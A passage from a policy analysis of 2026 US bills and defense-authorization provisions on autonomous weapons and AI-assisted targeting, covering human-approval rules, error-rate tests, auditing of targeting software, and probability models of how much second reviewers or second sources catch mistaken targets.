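Slotkin's bill would let the secretary of defense waive the ban on autonomous lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances" affecting national security. According to Just Security, the waiver would also require showing that the system's error rate does not exceed that of trained human operators performing similar functions. None of the other bills has a comparable test. It addresses a fair objection to human approval, that people make mistakes too, and requiring their approval could lead to more deaths if a machine reliably made fewer.

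An early version of Maven would have failed the test. It correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. These figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show why the test conditions matter. A system could match people in a desert trial and do far worse in a snowy city. The department would have to decide which conditions count and which people to compare the system with.

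It would also have to decide what counts as an error. Missing a tank and mistaking a bus for a tank are both errors, but only the second leads directly to civilian deaths. A system that missed fewer tanks than a careful crew but struck more buses could have the same overall error rate. The comparison should be between their rates of wrongful attack on the same cases.

An error rate also leaves out volume. If people and machines both choose wrongly 2% of the time, a staff that processes 100 targets a day would make two mistakes, and a system that processes 1,000 would make 20. According to Just Security, the first day of the Iran campaign reached ten times the pace possible before Maven. With equal accuracy, ten times the pace would mean ten times as many wrongful strikes, unless the extra speed shortened the war or replaced strikes that would have done more harm.

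The test would apply only to autonomous weapons that need a waiver. Software that recommends targets to a human would not have to meet it, even if the human accepted every recommendation.

### What five seconds could achieve

Only ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* proposes a specific length of time, a minimum of five seconds. ARI bases this on research into situational awareness, which includes how quickly people can grasp what is happening around them. In less than about three seconds, people cannot form a minimal picture. Their understanding improves until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. ARI's sources are a laboratory study of how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe. The driver's task resembles that of an operator watching a live video feed, who has to see what is there and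 where it is going. It is much less like judging whether a building holds rockets, because looking at the roof for longer will not show what is inside.

ARI's own historical example also casts doubt on the five-second figure. In 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, and the operator had less than ten seconds to act. ARI concludes that in windows of ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless because the operator cannot process a recommendation and override it. ARI does describe five seconds as the lower end of what is possible rather than a good amount of time, and calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition" alongside training, good displays and a command culture that rewards scrutiny.

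In five seconds, an operator could notice a school bus in the picture or remember that a friendly patrol is in the area, but could not open the warehouse file, find the date on the newest photograph or telephone an analyst. A five-second minimum would also put almost no limit on the pace of a campaign, since one person could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes.

The proposal would mainly affect how weapons are designed. A weapon that must wait five seconds for a human decision needs a screen, a communications link and someone at the other end. Human approval would become the default, and commanders would have to justify removing it. ARI presents this as a second purpose of the five-second minimum, and it is a better argument for the rule than the research on drivers. But like Slotkin's waiver test, the rule would not apply to an officer who clicks through a list of buildings that software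 has nominated, because that is not an autonomous engagement.

### What the defense authorization act took up

Bills like these seldom pass on their own, so their sponsors introduced them shortly before Congress drafted the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027, hoping to get the language into it. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and includes substantial parts of Kelly's. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly had pressed for this.

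Section 1647 of the Senate draft covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting, so it would apply to decision support. The department would have to design and use these systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", which means much the same as it does in Kelly's bill. Officials would review each system and place it in one of two risk tiers, each with its own level of human judgment. Operators would train to question and override AI outputs. Section 1653 would direct the secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command. Its purpose is similar to that of Schiff's bill, but it leaves the details to the secretary.

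The Senate draft also adopted Slotkin's three bans but, Just Security notes, dropped the waiver. Dropping it made the ban on unsupervised lethal weapons firmer, but also removed Slotkin's error test, which was attached to the waiver. Beyer's bill came after the committee had finished, and Section 1647, as Just Security describes it, has no equivalent of the second-source check. The officer with the warehouse file would have more training and a clearer right to refuse, but no specific duty to look at anything beyond the software's recommendation.

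Section 1524 of the House bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to software for planning and target development. The updated directive would have to cover human responsibility, intervention and training, sort systems into categories, and limit how the military may use each category. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change", because planners now ask software what to attack and with which weapons, whereas groups of experts used to check one another. Section 1524 applies earlier in the targeting process than most of the Senate bills, but it would list the subjects to cover and leave the Pentagon to write the rules. The June letter from ARI and its partners objected to this kind of discretion.

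The act was not yet law as of 8 December. The House had passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text based on the House bill and their own committee's draft. The House committee released what it called the final version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) treated the two releases as separate versions. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the House Rules Committee planned to take up the House committee's 4,110-page bill on 9 December. The Senate wanted to combine the act with other legislation, including a measure to fund the government past that Friday. Sections 1647, 1653 and 1524 belong to the summer versions, and negotiators could keep, rewrite or drop them in a final agreement.

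### The argument from speed

Some attacks leave no time for anyone to approve each shot. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound reaches a ship about half a minute after coming into view 30 kilometres away. A hundred drones flying at 150 kilometres an hour cover the last five kilometres to a base in two minutes, which would give one operator approving every shot 1.2 seconds per drone. A rule that required approval for each shot in such attacks would get the defenders killed. For decades, the US military has used weapons that can fire without a human decision on each shot, such as the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system on ships. Congress also accepts the need for them. The House committee's December text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic capabilities" against small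 drones.

The sponsors have mostly conceded this point by exempting some defensive weapons. Beyer's bill exempts missile defence and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. Kelly's bill still allows autonomous weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. Gillibrand's bill allows supervised autonomous weapons for "local defense" against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they shoot at objects, not people.

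But exemptions are hard to draft, and the critics have a stronger case here than the sponsors admit. Gillibrand's exemption covers installations with personnel, and ships, vehicles or aircraft with people on board. It would not cover a platoon on foot in a field, an uncrewed radar station or a drone boat. To field an autonomous defence for any of these, the department would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution naming the system, and the authorization would expire after three years. The bill sets a faster procedure for such resolutions, but the committee may still take 20 days before the chamber can act, and an enemy may be changing its drones every few weeks. Beyer's exemption for interceptors other than US missile defence has a similar gap, because it does not clearly apply when US forces shoot down drones aimed at an ally's city.

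These are reasons to write wider exemptions for defence. They do not show that an officer should spend less time reviewing a warehouse as a target when it will still be there tomorrow, because the attacker largely chooses the pace of a planned air campaign.

Speed can matter in attack as well. ARI presents the case for speed fairly, even though it favours a fixed minimum. The side that observes, decides and acts faster can hit a rocket launcher before it fires or moves, and a slow approval might mean that the rockets land on a town. ARI replies, following the defence analyst Paul Scharre, that a human can often stay in the loop without much delay, since the person only has to authorise the target and the weapon steers itself. That is a good answer to the claim that any approval is too slow, but a weaker one if approval is supposed to catch bad intelligence, because a person can catch little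 in a few seconds.

### Lost communications

ARI considers jamming the strongest operational argument for autonomy. Any capable enemy will try to cut the link between a drone and its operator. If the drone may not attack without fresh approval, jamming makes it useless. Jammers cost much less than a fleet of drones, so a human-approval rule could give the enemy a cheap defence against a large part of the US force.

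Schiff's bill addresses lost contact most directly. An uncrewed weapon that loses contact could not select new targets by itself, but it could still attack targets that an authorised operator had selected earlier. A drone on its way to the warehouse could therefore finish its mission through heavy jamming. The drawback is that a drone sent to find mobile launchers, with no particular launcher selected in advance, would have to hold fire or return once the link failed.

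Whether that sacrifice is worth making depends on how often the drone would be wrong. ARI observes that nobody can recall a weapon without a link, so nobody could stop a mistaken attack. The enemy jamming the drone may also be sending it false signals. Kelly's answer to jamming is less convincing. His bill would require mechanisms that enable "manual control" when a system is jammed or spoofed, but an operator cannot take manual control of a distant drone without a working link. The qualifier "when appropriate given system design" presumably exempts such cases, so the requirement would not apply where the problem is worst.

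### Rivals without such rules

Opponents of fixed rules also fear that only the United States would follow them. If a rival lets its machines fire at once while American weapons wait for approval, American soldiers will suffer for it, and the war may last longer and kill more civilians. US diplomats made a version of this argument in Geneva when they resisted the word "control". The argument doesn't depend on the rival's AI being very accurate, because a fast and careless attacker could still win a fight decided by the first shot.

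The law of war requires a country to take feasible precautions even when its enemy does not. ARI argues that an enemy can exploit a force that depends on unsupervised AI by corrupting its training data or by altering objects so that the software misreads them. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The tape would not usually fool a person, so the approver also protects the force against deception. This argument is strongest for errors that are obvious to the human eye. If an enemy plants false documents or stages activity at a warehouse, the approver may be deceived as easily as the software.

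Opponents of the rules have not shown how many engagements a military would lose because of a given delay, and supporters have not shown how many deceptions an approver would catch. These numbers probably differ between a dogfight and a bombing campaign, which is a reason not to set the same time limit for both.

### Control through design and tasking

Another objection is that people already control weapons long before the final approval. Engineers decide what a weapon can recognise, and testers find out where it fails. A commander then chooses the area, the period and the kind of target, and decides to launch. A homing torpedo works this way, and few people consider it out of human control even though nobody approves its last turn. On this view, a final approval adds little to good engineering and careful orders, and requiring it by law might draw money and attention away from both.

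The British Ministry of Defence took a similar position in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. It opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", but accepted that people could exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance instead of supervising it in real time. It gave the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, when its defensive systems may have to fire faster than a person could react. The American bills also rely on control exercised in advance. Under Gillibrand's bill, a petition to Congress for a new autonomous weapon would have to describe the human judgment involved "even if the system operates autonomously during the engagement phase".

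This account is persuasive for a torpedo in open water, where almost everything the weapon can detect is a ship, but less so for a weapon in a city. The engineers cannot know that a furniture dealer will take over the warehouse, and the duty to verify a target applies to that building on the day of the attack. Machine learning also weakens design as a form of control, because a trained system can fail without warning in conditions its training did not cover. ARI cites Maven's image recognition, which was trained on pictures of the Middle East and was of little use in Ukraine until its developers added pictures from there.

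Control through tasking is also weaker when software helps write the tasks. A commander who gives a drone ten buildings to attack may only have accepted a list from an AI system. The case for relying on early human decisions is therefore strongest when people did the early work themselves.

### Rules that may go out of date

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the Air Force, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge will be "loosening the restrictions in a timely fashion" as AI improves. A law written to address the failures of 2026 could still require a human approver after AI had improved so much that the approver made results worse. Congress is slow to revisit technical rules, and few members would want to be seen voting to let machines kill people without human approval.

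An expiry date, which Beyer's second-source check has, would partly solve this. A test like Slotkin's would work better because it would relax the rule when the machine's measured performance justified it, rather than on a date chosen in advance. Either approach needs evidence about what approvers do. Beyer's bill would require a report within a year on how much its procedures had delayed or prevented the use of force. It would not require the department to count how many of the prevented strikes had been aimed at the wrong target, so Congress would not learn whether the checks had saved anyone.

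## Routine audits and one policy for the whole government

Congress would need audits to learn whether approvers stop mistaken strikes. In an audit, people who do not run a system carry out a planned examination of its records, performance and use. Armed forces already investigate some strikes after a public outcry, but these investigations start from cases that went badly, so they cannot show how common such cases are. A routine audit examines ordinary cases on a fixed schedule, including strikes that nobody complained about and target nominations that an officer refused.

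### What the auditors would examine

The age and origin of the evidence are the easiest things to check, because software can check them for every nomination. Auditors would want to know the date of the newest photograph or intercept in each file and the source of each item. A year-old photograph may be recent enough for a bridge but not for a warehouse whose tenants change, and an hour-old one may be too old for a mobile launcher. Origin matters because three reports that the warehouse holds rockets add little to a single report if all three come from one informant.

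Measuring errors takes more work, because reviewers would have to draw a random sample of nominations and rebuild each case from the raw material without seeing the first verdict. They should record the type of mistake, since a program that confuses trucks with launchers needs a different repair from a database full of old addresses. The sample has to come from everything the software nominated. If it covers only the targets that the force struck, it leaves out the mistakes that people caught, which are the evidence that approval works.

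Auditors would also measure how often officers reject recommendations and how long they take to decide. A rejection rate of 1% could mean that the software is excellent or that officers are not checking its recommendations. If the sample shows that 5% of nominations were wrong and officers rejected only 1%, they caught at most a fifth of the mistakes. Short decision times are more informative than long ones, since an officer cannot read a forty-page file in eight seconds but may keep it open for ten minutes without reading it. Both measures become less useful once officers know that their careers depend on them, because officers can appear careful by rejecting one weak nomination a day and leaving the others open for longer.

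Finally, auditors would compare what the force expected from each strike with what happened, including whether a targeted warehouse held rockets and how many people died. Aerial pictures show damage to buildings much better than casualties, so auditors would also need hospital records, witnesses and reports of civilian harm collected by groups such as Airwars.

### The records an audit needs

Auditors can do little of this unless the system saves the right things when the officer decides.

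| Record | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with dates and origins | Whether the evidence was old, or came from a single source |
| Model version and settings | Whether errors rose after an update |
| Confidence score and warnings on the screen | Whether the officer followed a number or dismissed a warning |
| Reviewer's identity and role | Whether some reviewers never refuse, and whether two approvers were independent |
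| Time spent, and which items the reviewer opened | Whether the reviewer could have examined the evidence |
| Decision and reason | What the reviewer believed, and on what basis |

The system has to copy the inputs as the officer saw them, because targeting databases change. After a bad strike on a warehouse, someone may correct its entry, and an auditor who opened the file a month later would find a furniture dealer listed there. The system also has to save any warnings, because an auditor who had only the database might conclude that nobody could have known about the error. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab school strike.

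The approver has to write out the reason rather than choose it from a menu. A menu entry such as "valid military objective" would fit every approval, whereas an auditor can test a sentence that names the decisive photograph. If each sentence took a minute to write, 1,000 nominations in a day would add about 17 hours of work, a tenth of the time needed to review each nomination once for ten minutes.

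### Who could audit secret systems

An outside auditor needs clearance to see the files and enough independence to report unfavorable figures, at least to Congress. The Pentagon's inspector general has cleared staff and legal authority to audit the department, but the secretary of defense can stop an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, as long as Congress gets an explanation. President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, which may make their successors more cautious.

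The Government Accountability Office is more independent because it works for Congress. It has staff with security clearances and long experience with weapons programmes, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. Research centres such as RAND employ people who understand both statistics and targeting, but the centres depend on Pentagon contracts. The company that built the software should explain how it works and supply the logs, but should not assess the results.

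The inspector general could draw the sample, so that commanders could not choose the cases, and bring in analysts from a command that had no part in the strikes. The Government Accountability Office could repeat a small part of the audit to check the auditors.

### A worked example

Suppose auditors expect about 5% of nominations to be wrong and want an estimate within 2 percentage points, at 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

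n = z² × p × (1 − p) ÷ e²

Here p is the expected error rate, 0.05; e is the margin of error, 0.02; and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The required sample is 3.84 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0004, or about 456 cases. If auditors drew many samples of this size, about 95% of their estimates would fall within 2 percentage points of the true rate.

At four hours a case, that is about 1,820 hours, or roughly eight weeks for six people. This is a modest amount of work for a system that can support 1,000 strikes in a day. Auditors checking only one batch of 1,000 nominations would need about 314 cases, because the sample would be a large part of the batch. Narrowing the margin of error to 1 point would take about 1,825 cases.

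The formula assumes that errors are independent, but in targeting they often will not be. One outdated map can introduce errors into every nomination in a district. If auditors draw nominations in batches of ten, each from a single district, and the correlation between errors within a batch is 0.2, they will need 2.8 times as many cases, or about 1,280, for the same precision. Drawing single nominations from many districts avoids most of this increase.

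Auditors would also learn much less about the approvers than about the software from a sample of 456 cases. At an error rate of 5%, the sample would contain only about 23 mistaken nominations. If officers had refused 12 of them, auditors would estimate that officers catch about half of all mistakes, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 70%. To estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, auditors would need about 96 mistaken nominations, and so about 1,920 cases. They could reduce this number by sampling more heavily where they expect mistakes, such as among files with old photographs, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

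### Why the true answer is often unknown

This arithmetic assumes that reviewers can tell which nominations were wrong, but a bomb destroys much of the evidence. A second explosion inside the warehouse suggests that it held rockets. If there is no second explosion, that proves little, because someone may have moved the rockets that morning. Investigators can rarely visit a site in enemy territory. If an officer refuses a strike, the building survives, but analysts may stop watching it and never find out whether the refusal was right.

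People are harder to classify than buildings because a body seldom carries proof of which organisation the person belonged to. If the force counts the dead as fighters because they were on its list, the list will always look accurate. Reviewers who work from the original photographs can also repeat the mistake that led to the strike.

Cases that reviewers cannot decide can easily add more uncertainty than sampling does. Suppose that 23 of the 456 nominations are wrong and reviewers cannot decide about another 46. The error rate could then be anything from 5% to 15%, and a larger sample would not narrow that range. Auditors should report undecided cases separately, because counting them as correct would reward a force for collecting less evidence. They should also judge separately whether the decision was reasonable given the information available and whether the target was what the file claimed.

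Auditors could test reviewers with cases whose answers are already known. Airport security agencies similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. For targeting, this would have to happen in exercises, using old files on places that troops later reached. It would show what reviewers can catch under test conditions, though they may behave differently with an aircraft waiting.

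### Testing, logging and incident clauses in the 2026 proposals

| Proposal | Testing | Records and incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Realistic tests before deployment, with adversarial conditions where feasible | Logs and continuous monitoring; AI companies report security incidents and worrying model behaviour |
| Schiff | Tests with a realistic civilian presence, and of how people and machines work together | Monitoring; a repository of incidents and system failures |
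| Kelly | Tests that improve operators' understanding | Records of targeting decisions |
| Coons and Reed | Tests throughout the system's life | Monitoring after deployment |
| Senate draft, section 1647 | Realistic tests and a review of risk to "nontargets" | A repository of failures |
| House bill, section 1502 | Covers problems that come up in testing | A program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities |
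| House bill, section 1524 | Testing rules in an updated Directive 3000.09 | Auditability and traceability rules in the same update |

Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill comes closest to requiring the records an auditor needs. It calls for logs and retention "sufficient to support oversight, investigation, and after-action review". That would be a good standard if someone enforced it, but the bill does not list the records, set a retention period or name an auditor. The bill would also require the department to document each application's known limitations and failure modes. Congress would normally receive a summary of the test results 15 days before the first deployment of a new category of application.

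Schiff's testing clause is the strongest because it would include civilians in the test and would examine the approver as well as the software. It would require testing whichever purchasing route the department used, including fast-track purchases. Just Security points out that the broader testing clauses often don't specify what to measure, what score is good enough or who decides.

Section 1502, which Representative Sara Jacobs championed, began as section 1501 of a subcommittee draft in May. A summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities from development and testing through operation. A law firm's alert, *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), called it the first of its kind in the department. The proposal provides for protected disclosures,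 which would help an analyst who is afraid to report a faulty system that a commander likes. But the alert found other details vague, and the program's coverage depends on what the department counts as an incident.

A repository of technical failures could leave out the warehouse strike, even if everyone in the furniture store died. The rockets had left a year earlier, but the software read the photograph correctly, found the building and ranked it as its designers intended, and nobody hacked it.

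Gillibrand's incident clause does not list civilian deaths among the incidents that companies would have to report, though the secretary could add others. It would require companies that supply the most capable AI models to report stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), foreign spying, data tampering, security holes and alarming model behaviour, some within 72 hours and the rest within seven days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines AI incident response in similarly narrow terms, as a matter of degraded performance and lost or leaked data.

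According to Just Security, few of the proposals specifically require anyone to monitor or report civilian harm, or failures such as overreliance on the machine. None of the Senate bills systematically requires a civilian harm assessment specific to AI, or a review of strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. It would fix much of this if a credible report of civilian deaths after an AI-assisted strike also opened an entry in the repository, whether or not anyone had found a fault in the software. The repository should also include nominations that a person refused because the target was wrong, so that it records when human checking works as well as when it fails.

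### What Congress has already required

Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a common method for assessing its AI models, but sets no minimum level of performance. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the method is due in June 2027 and that the department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The second deadline falls almost two years after the Iran war began.

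The law also counts a system as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a targeting program for one special operations unit might not. As Basumallik and colleagues observe, some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A better threshold would be the number of strikes a system supports or the number of people at risk from its mistakes.

Another section of the 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress in writing within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 and to give its reasons. An earlier act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. These rules help Congress track autonomous weapons, but they barely cover software that gives an officer a list of targets.

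### The civilian harm and weapons-testing offices since 2025

Audits also need staff, and two Pentagon organisations that could have done much of the work have shrunk.

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. It assigned specialists to military commands and created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons from past strikes and find patterns that an investigation of one strike cannot reveal, such as crews repeatedly failing to notice people inside buildings. In early 2025 the department moved to close the centre and the related policy office. Congress had written the centre into law, so the department could cut its staff more easily than abolish it. Just Security reports that resources for this work have fallen drastically, although the legal and policy framework formally remains. The administration has also cut resources for assessing civilian harm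 and reviewing operations afterwards. Kelly's bill would require a civilian harm office, but it does not connect that office to the bill's AI provisions.

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The Pentagon argued that the office duplicated other testing and delayed new weapons. The military services run their own tests, but they also want their new weapons to succeed, so Congress created a separate office in 1983. Kelly's bill would make its director responsible for certifying unsupervised autonomous weapons, a demanding task for a staff of 46 that already assesses ships, aircraft and missiles.

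One section of the House committee's December text of the defense authorization act covers the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another covers regional test centres and a national repository of test facilities. More test sites would help, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a pass and tell a commander when a system has failed.

### Which rules bind which agencies

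A targeting file can pass through several agencies with different rules on AI before it reaches an officer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency might label a warehouse in a satellite photograph, the CIA might add an informant's report, and a military command might combine them in Maven.

Civilian agencies follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, known as M-25-21. For AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, it requires testing before use, an assessment of likely effects, continued monitoring and human oversight. The Pentagon must apply the memorandum to some of its ordinary office software, but not to national security systems. Federal law defines these to include systems for intelligence, for the command and control of military forces, and for equipment that is part of a weapon, but not systems for routine administration such as payroll. Software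 that ranks buildings for attack is exempt, so the published rules on testing may be stricter for a civilian agency's benefits software than for software that helps choose bombing targets.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but largely omits decision-support systems. The intelligence agencies follow directives from the Director of National Intelligence and long-standing surveillance rules, which focus on Americans' privacy and offer little protection to foreigners living near a target.

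The Biden administration tried to fill this gap in October 2024 with National Security Memorandum 25 and an accompanying framework for AI in national security. The framework banned some uses and required risk assessments, testing, staff training and human oversight for others. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless trained staff oversaw the estimate and the AI had been rigorously tested. It required agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses.

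The framework was the common policy for just over 19 months, until President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance".

### What the 2026 strategy and orders changed

The Pentagon had changed direction before June. In his AI strategy memo of 9 January, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". He told the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", a line quoted by Basumallik and colleagues that refers to AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Liang reports that the department also began requiring AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Suppliers' contracts are a poor substitute for public law, but they had been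 one of the few limits on military AI that the department could not remove by itself.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing rapid adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, argues that the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights. Both descriptions fit much of the text, which criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to adopt the newest models quickly.

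But the memorandum also begins to set a new common policy. It gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue rules for AI in all national security systems. The rules must include reporting requirements and be consistent with M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", which the officials decide. The memorandum also called for standard testing methods from the National Security Agency's director and the Director of National Intelligence by early October. If the rules follow M-25-21 closely, targeting software would have to meet testing and monitoring requirements that did not previously apply to it, but officials could require much less. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so the public may never see the rules that matter most for targeting.

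According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an executive order of 2 June created a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of advanced AI. The order matters less here because a model could pass every such assessment and still mistake a furniture store for a rocket depot.

Congress could make some of the rules more durable. Section 1524 of the House bill would give the Pentagon a year to update Directive 3000.09, compared with the President's 90 days, but it specifies the update's contents in more detail.

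### The case for one policy, and the objections

A common policy would be most useful where one agency relies on another's work. It could require an agency that shares an item from a target file to include the item's date, origin and any AI processing. The officer would then see that the label "rocket store" came from a program's analysis of a three-year-old photograph. A shared definition of an error would let auditors compare systems, and a shared repository would let the CIA learn from a mistake in an Air Force program. A common policy would also stop an agency from avoiding a strict rule by handing a task to an agency with a looser one.

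A single policy for the whole government faces serious objections. A tax agency and a missile crew face different risks and have different amounts of time, so a rule that suits both may be too vague to help either. Agencies can share definitions more easily than secrets, because a government-wide list of weaknesses in targeting software would be extremely valuable to an enemy. Agencies that must agree on a text may also settle for whatever the most reluctant one will accept. Finally, a mistake in a single policy can affect every agency. If the policy counts only technical faults as incidents, every agency will overlook civilian deaths that had other causes.

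These problems are a reason to prefer a short list of common duties to one detailed manual. Every agency could keep the same records, use the same definition of a wrongful target and accept outside audits, but set its own time limits and approval levels. The list would also have to cover national security systems explicitly, or the exemption for those systems would defeat the list's purpose.

### Britain and Australia

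The British Ministry of Defence has put more of its AI rules in one place with JSP 936, its 2024 policy on dependable AI. The policy applies across the ministry and is not limited to autonomous weapons, so targeting software is not exempt merely because it cannot fire. It requires the main parts of the ministry to assess ethical risk throughout a system's life and to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, which gives an auditor a named person to question. But the ministry is still supervising itself, and the policy does not bind the rest of the British government.

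Australia's general policy on AI in government exempts the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies, much as the American policy does. In 2021 its defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which treats traceability as one of five main concerns, alongside responsibility, governance, trust and law. In talks on autonomous weapons, Australia has described control as a series of checks from design and legal review to training and use, an approach close to the British one. When the three countries fight together, an Australian officer may receive a recommendation from American software and have to decide on it under Australian rules. The officer would need to know how old the data was, and finding out would depend on what the Americans had recorded and were willing to share.

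## When a second check reduces errors in theory

Nobody will know how many mistaken targets approvers catch until someone audits the approvers. Simple probability can still show how much a second approver would help under different assumptions, and when one would make things worse.

In a hypothetical example, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One officer reviews them all and catches 60% of the wrong ones, so 40 get through. A second officer of equal skill then reviews the same nominations, and either officer can stop a strike. If the second officer's misses are unrelated to the first's, the second catches 60% of those 40, and 16 get through.

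### How shared mistakes reduce the gain

Let q be the share of wrong targets that each officer misses, here 0.4, and let r be the correlation between their misses. At r = 0, a miss by one officer makes a miss by the other no more likely. At r = 1, they always miss the same targets. The share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q)

To derive this formula, suppose the second officer copies the first one's verdict in a share r of cases and judges the rest independently. Both officers miss with probability q in the copied cases and q² in the others. Weighting these probabilities by r and 1 − r gives rq + (1 − r)q², which rearranges into the formula. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses the same relation to work out how much one AI system adds when it audits another.

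If the correlation r between the two officers' misses is 0.5, both officers miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%, of wrong targets. Out of 100 wrong targets, 28 get through, instead of the 16 expected if the misses were independent. The second officer would catch 60% of all wrong targets, but catches only 30% of those the first officer missed.

| Each officer catches | One officer lets through | Two officers, r = 0 | Two officers, r = 0.5 | Two officers, r = 0.9 |
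|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 28 | 38 |
| 45% | 55 | 30 | 43 | 53 |

Two officers who never speak to each other can still have correlated misses, because some mistakes are harder to see than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong targets have an obvious flaw, such as sofas on the loading dock, and each officer misses 10% of these. The other 50 have a subtle flaw, and each officer misses 70%. Each officer still misses 40 overall, but both miss about 25 of the same targets, compared with 16 if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation is about 0.38.

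Ghanem and Al-Bander recount a decades-old experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. People and machines can also find the same cases difficult. In breast screening, according to *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), growths that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. An officer who checks software may therefore be most likely to err on the targets that the software is most likely to get wrong.

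### A second source compared with a second person

Some mistakes don't show in the file, however carefully an officer reads it. Suppose that 25 of the 100 wrong nominations rest on outdated files with no sign that they are outdated. Each officer misses one in five of the other 75, or 15. One officer lets 40 through, as before. Two officers let through all 25 of the outdated ones and 3 of the others, which makes 28. A third officer would reduce the total to just under 26, and adding more officers could not bring it below 25.

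Suppose the second officer is replaced by someone who works from a different source, such as an analyst who knows the district. Suppose also that the analyst catches only 40% of the wrong targets, but the analyst's misses are unrelated to the first officer's. Of the 40 wrong targets that the first officer missed, the analyst catches 16, and 24 get through. The analyst stops more mistakes than any number of better reviewers who all read the same file.

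Ghanem and Al-Bander prove the general result for auditors that share components with the system they audit. They note that the result is limited because the correlation between two reviewers is not enough to determine how many mistakes are invisible to every reviewer. In the example with 50 subtle flaws, ten officers would let fewer than two wrong targets through, because each additional officer would have some chance of noticing a flaw the others missed. So before adding officers, a force would want to know whether the evidence of its mistakes is hard to see in the file or missing from it.

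Engineers call the use of different inputs functional diversity. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of US Navy navigators who compare a satellite fix with the ship's bearing to known landmarks. Downer adds that different inputs are rarely fully independent, since one storm can disturb several instruments. The analyst's misses may likewise be correlated with the first officer's. If that correlation were above about 0.17, a second reader of the file would do better than the analyst.

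Research on nuclear plant operators also supports changing the information used in a check before changing the person who does it. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), a paper on estimating human error, traces repeated mistakes to a wrong picture of the situation that persists from one action to the next. A new crew or a long gap between actions may not correct that picture, because an organisation can pass on its assumptions. Good new information from any source can correct it, as long as people do not explain it away.

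The new source must also be able to show the mistake. A new satellite photograph of the warehouse roof would be accurate, but it would not show whether rockets or furniture were underneath. It might show a furniture van outside, or it might show nothing useful.

### What a veto costs

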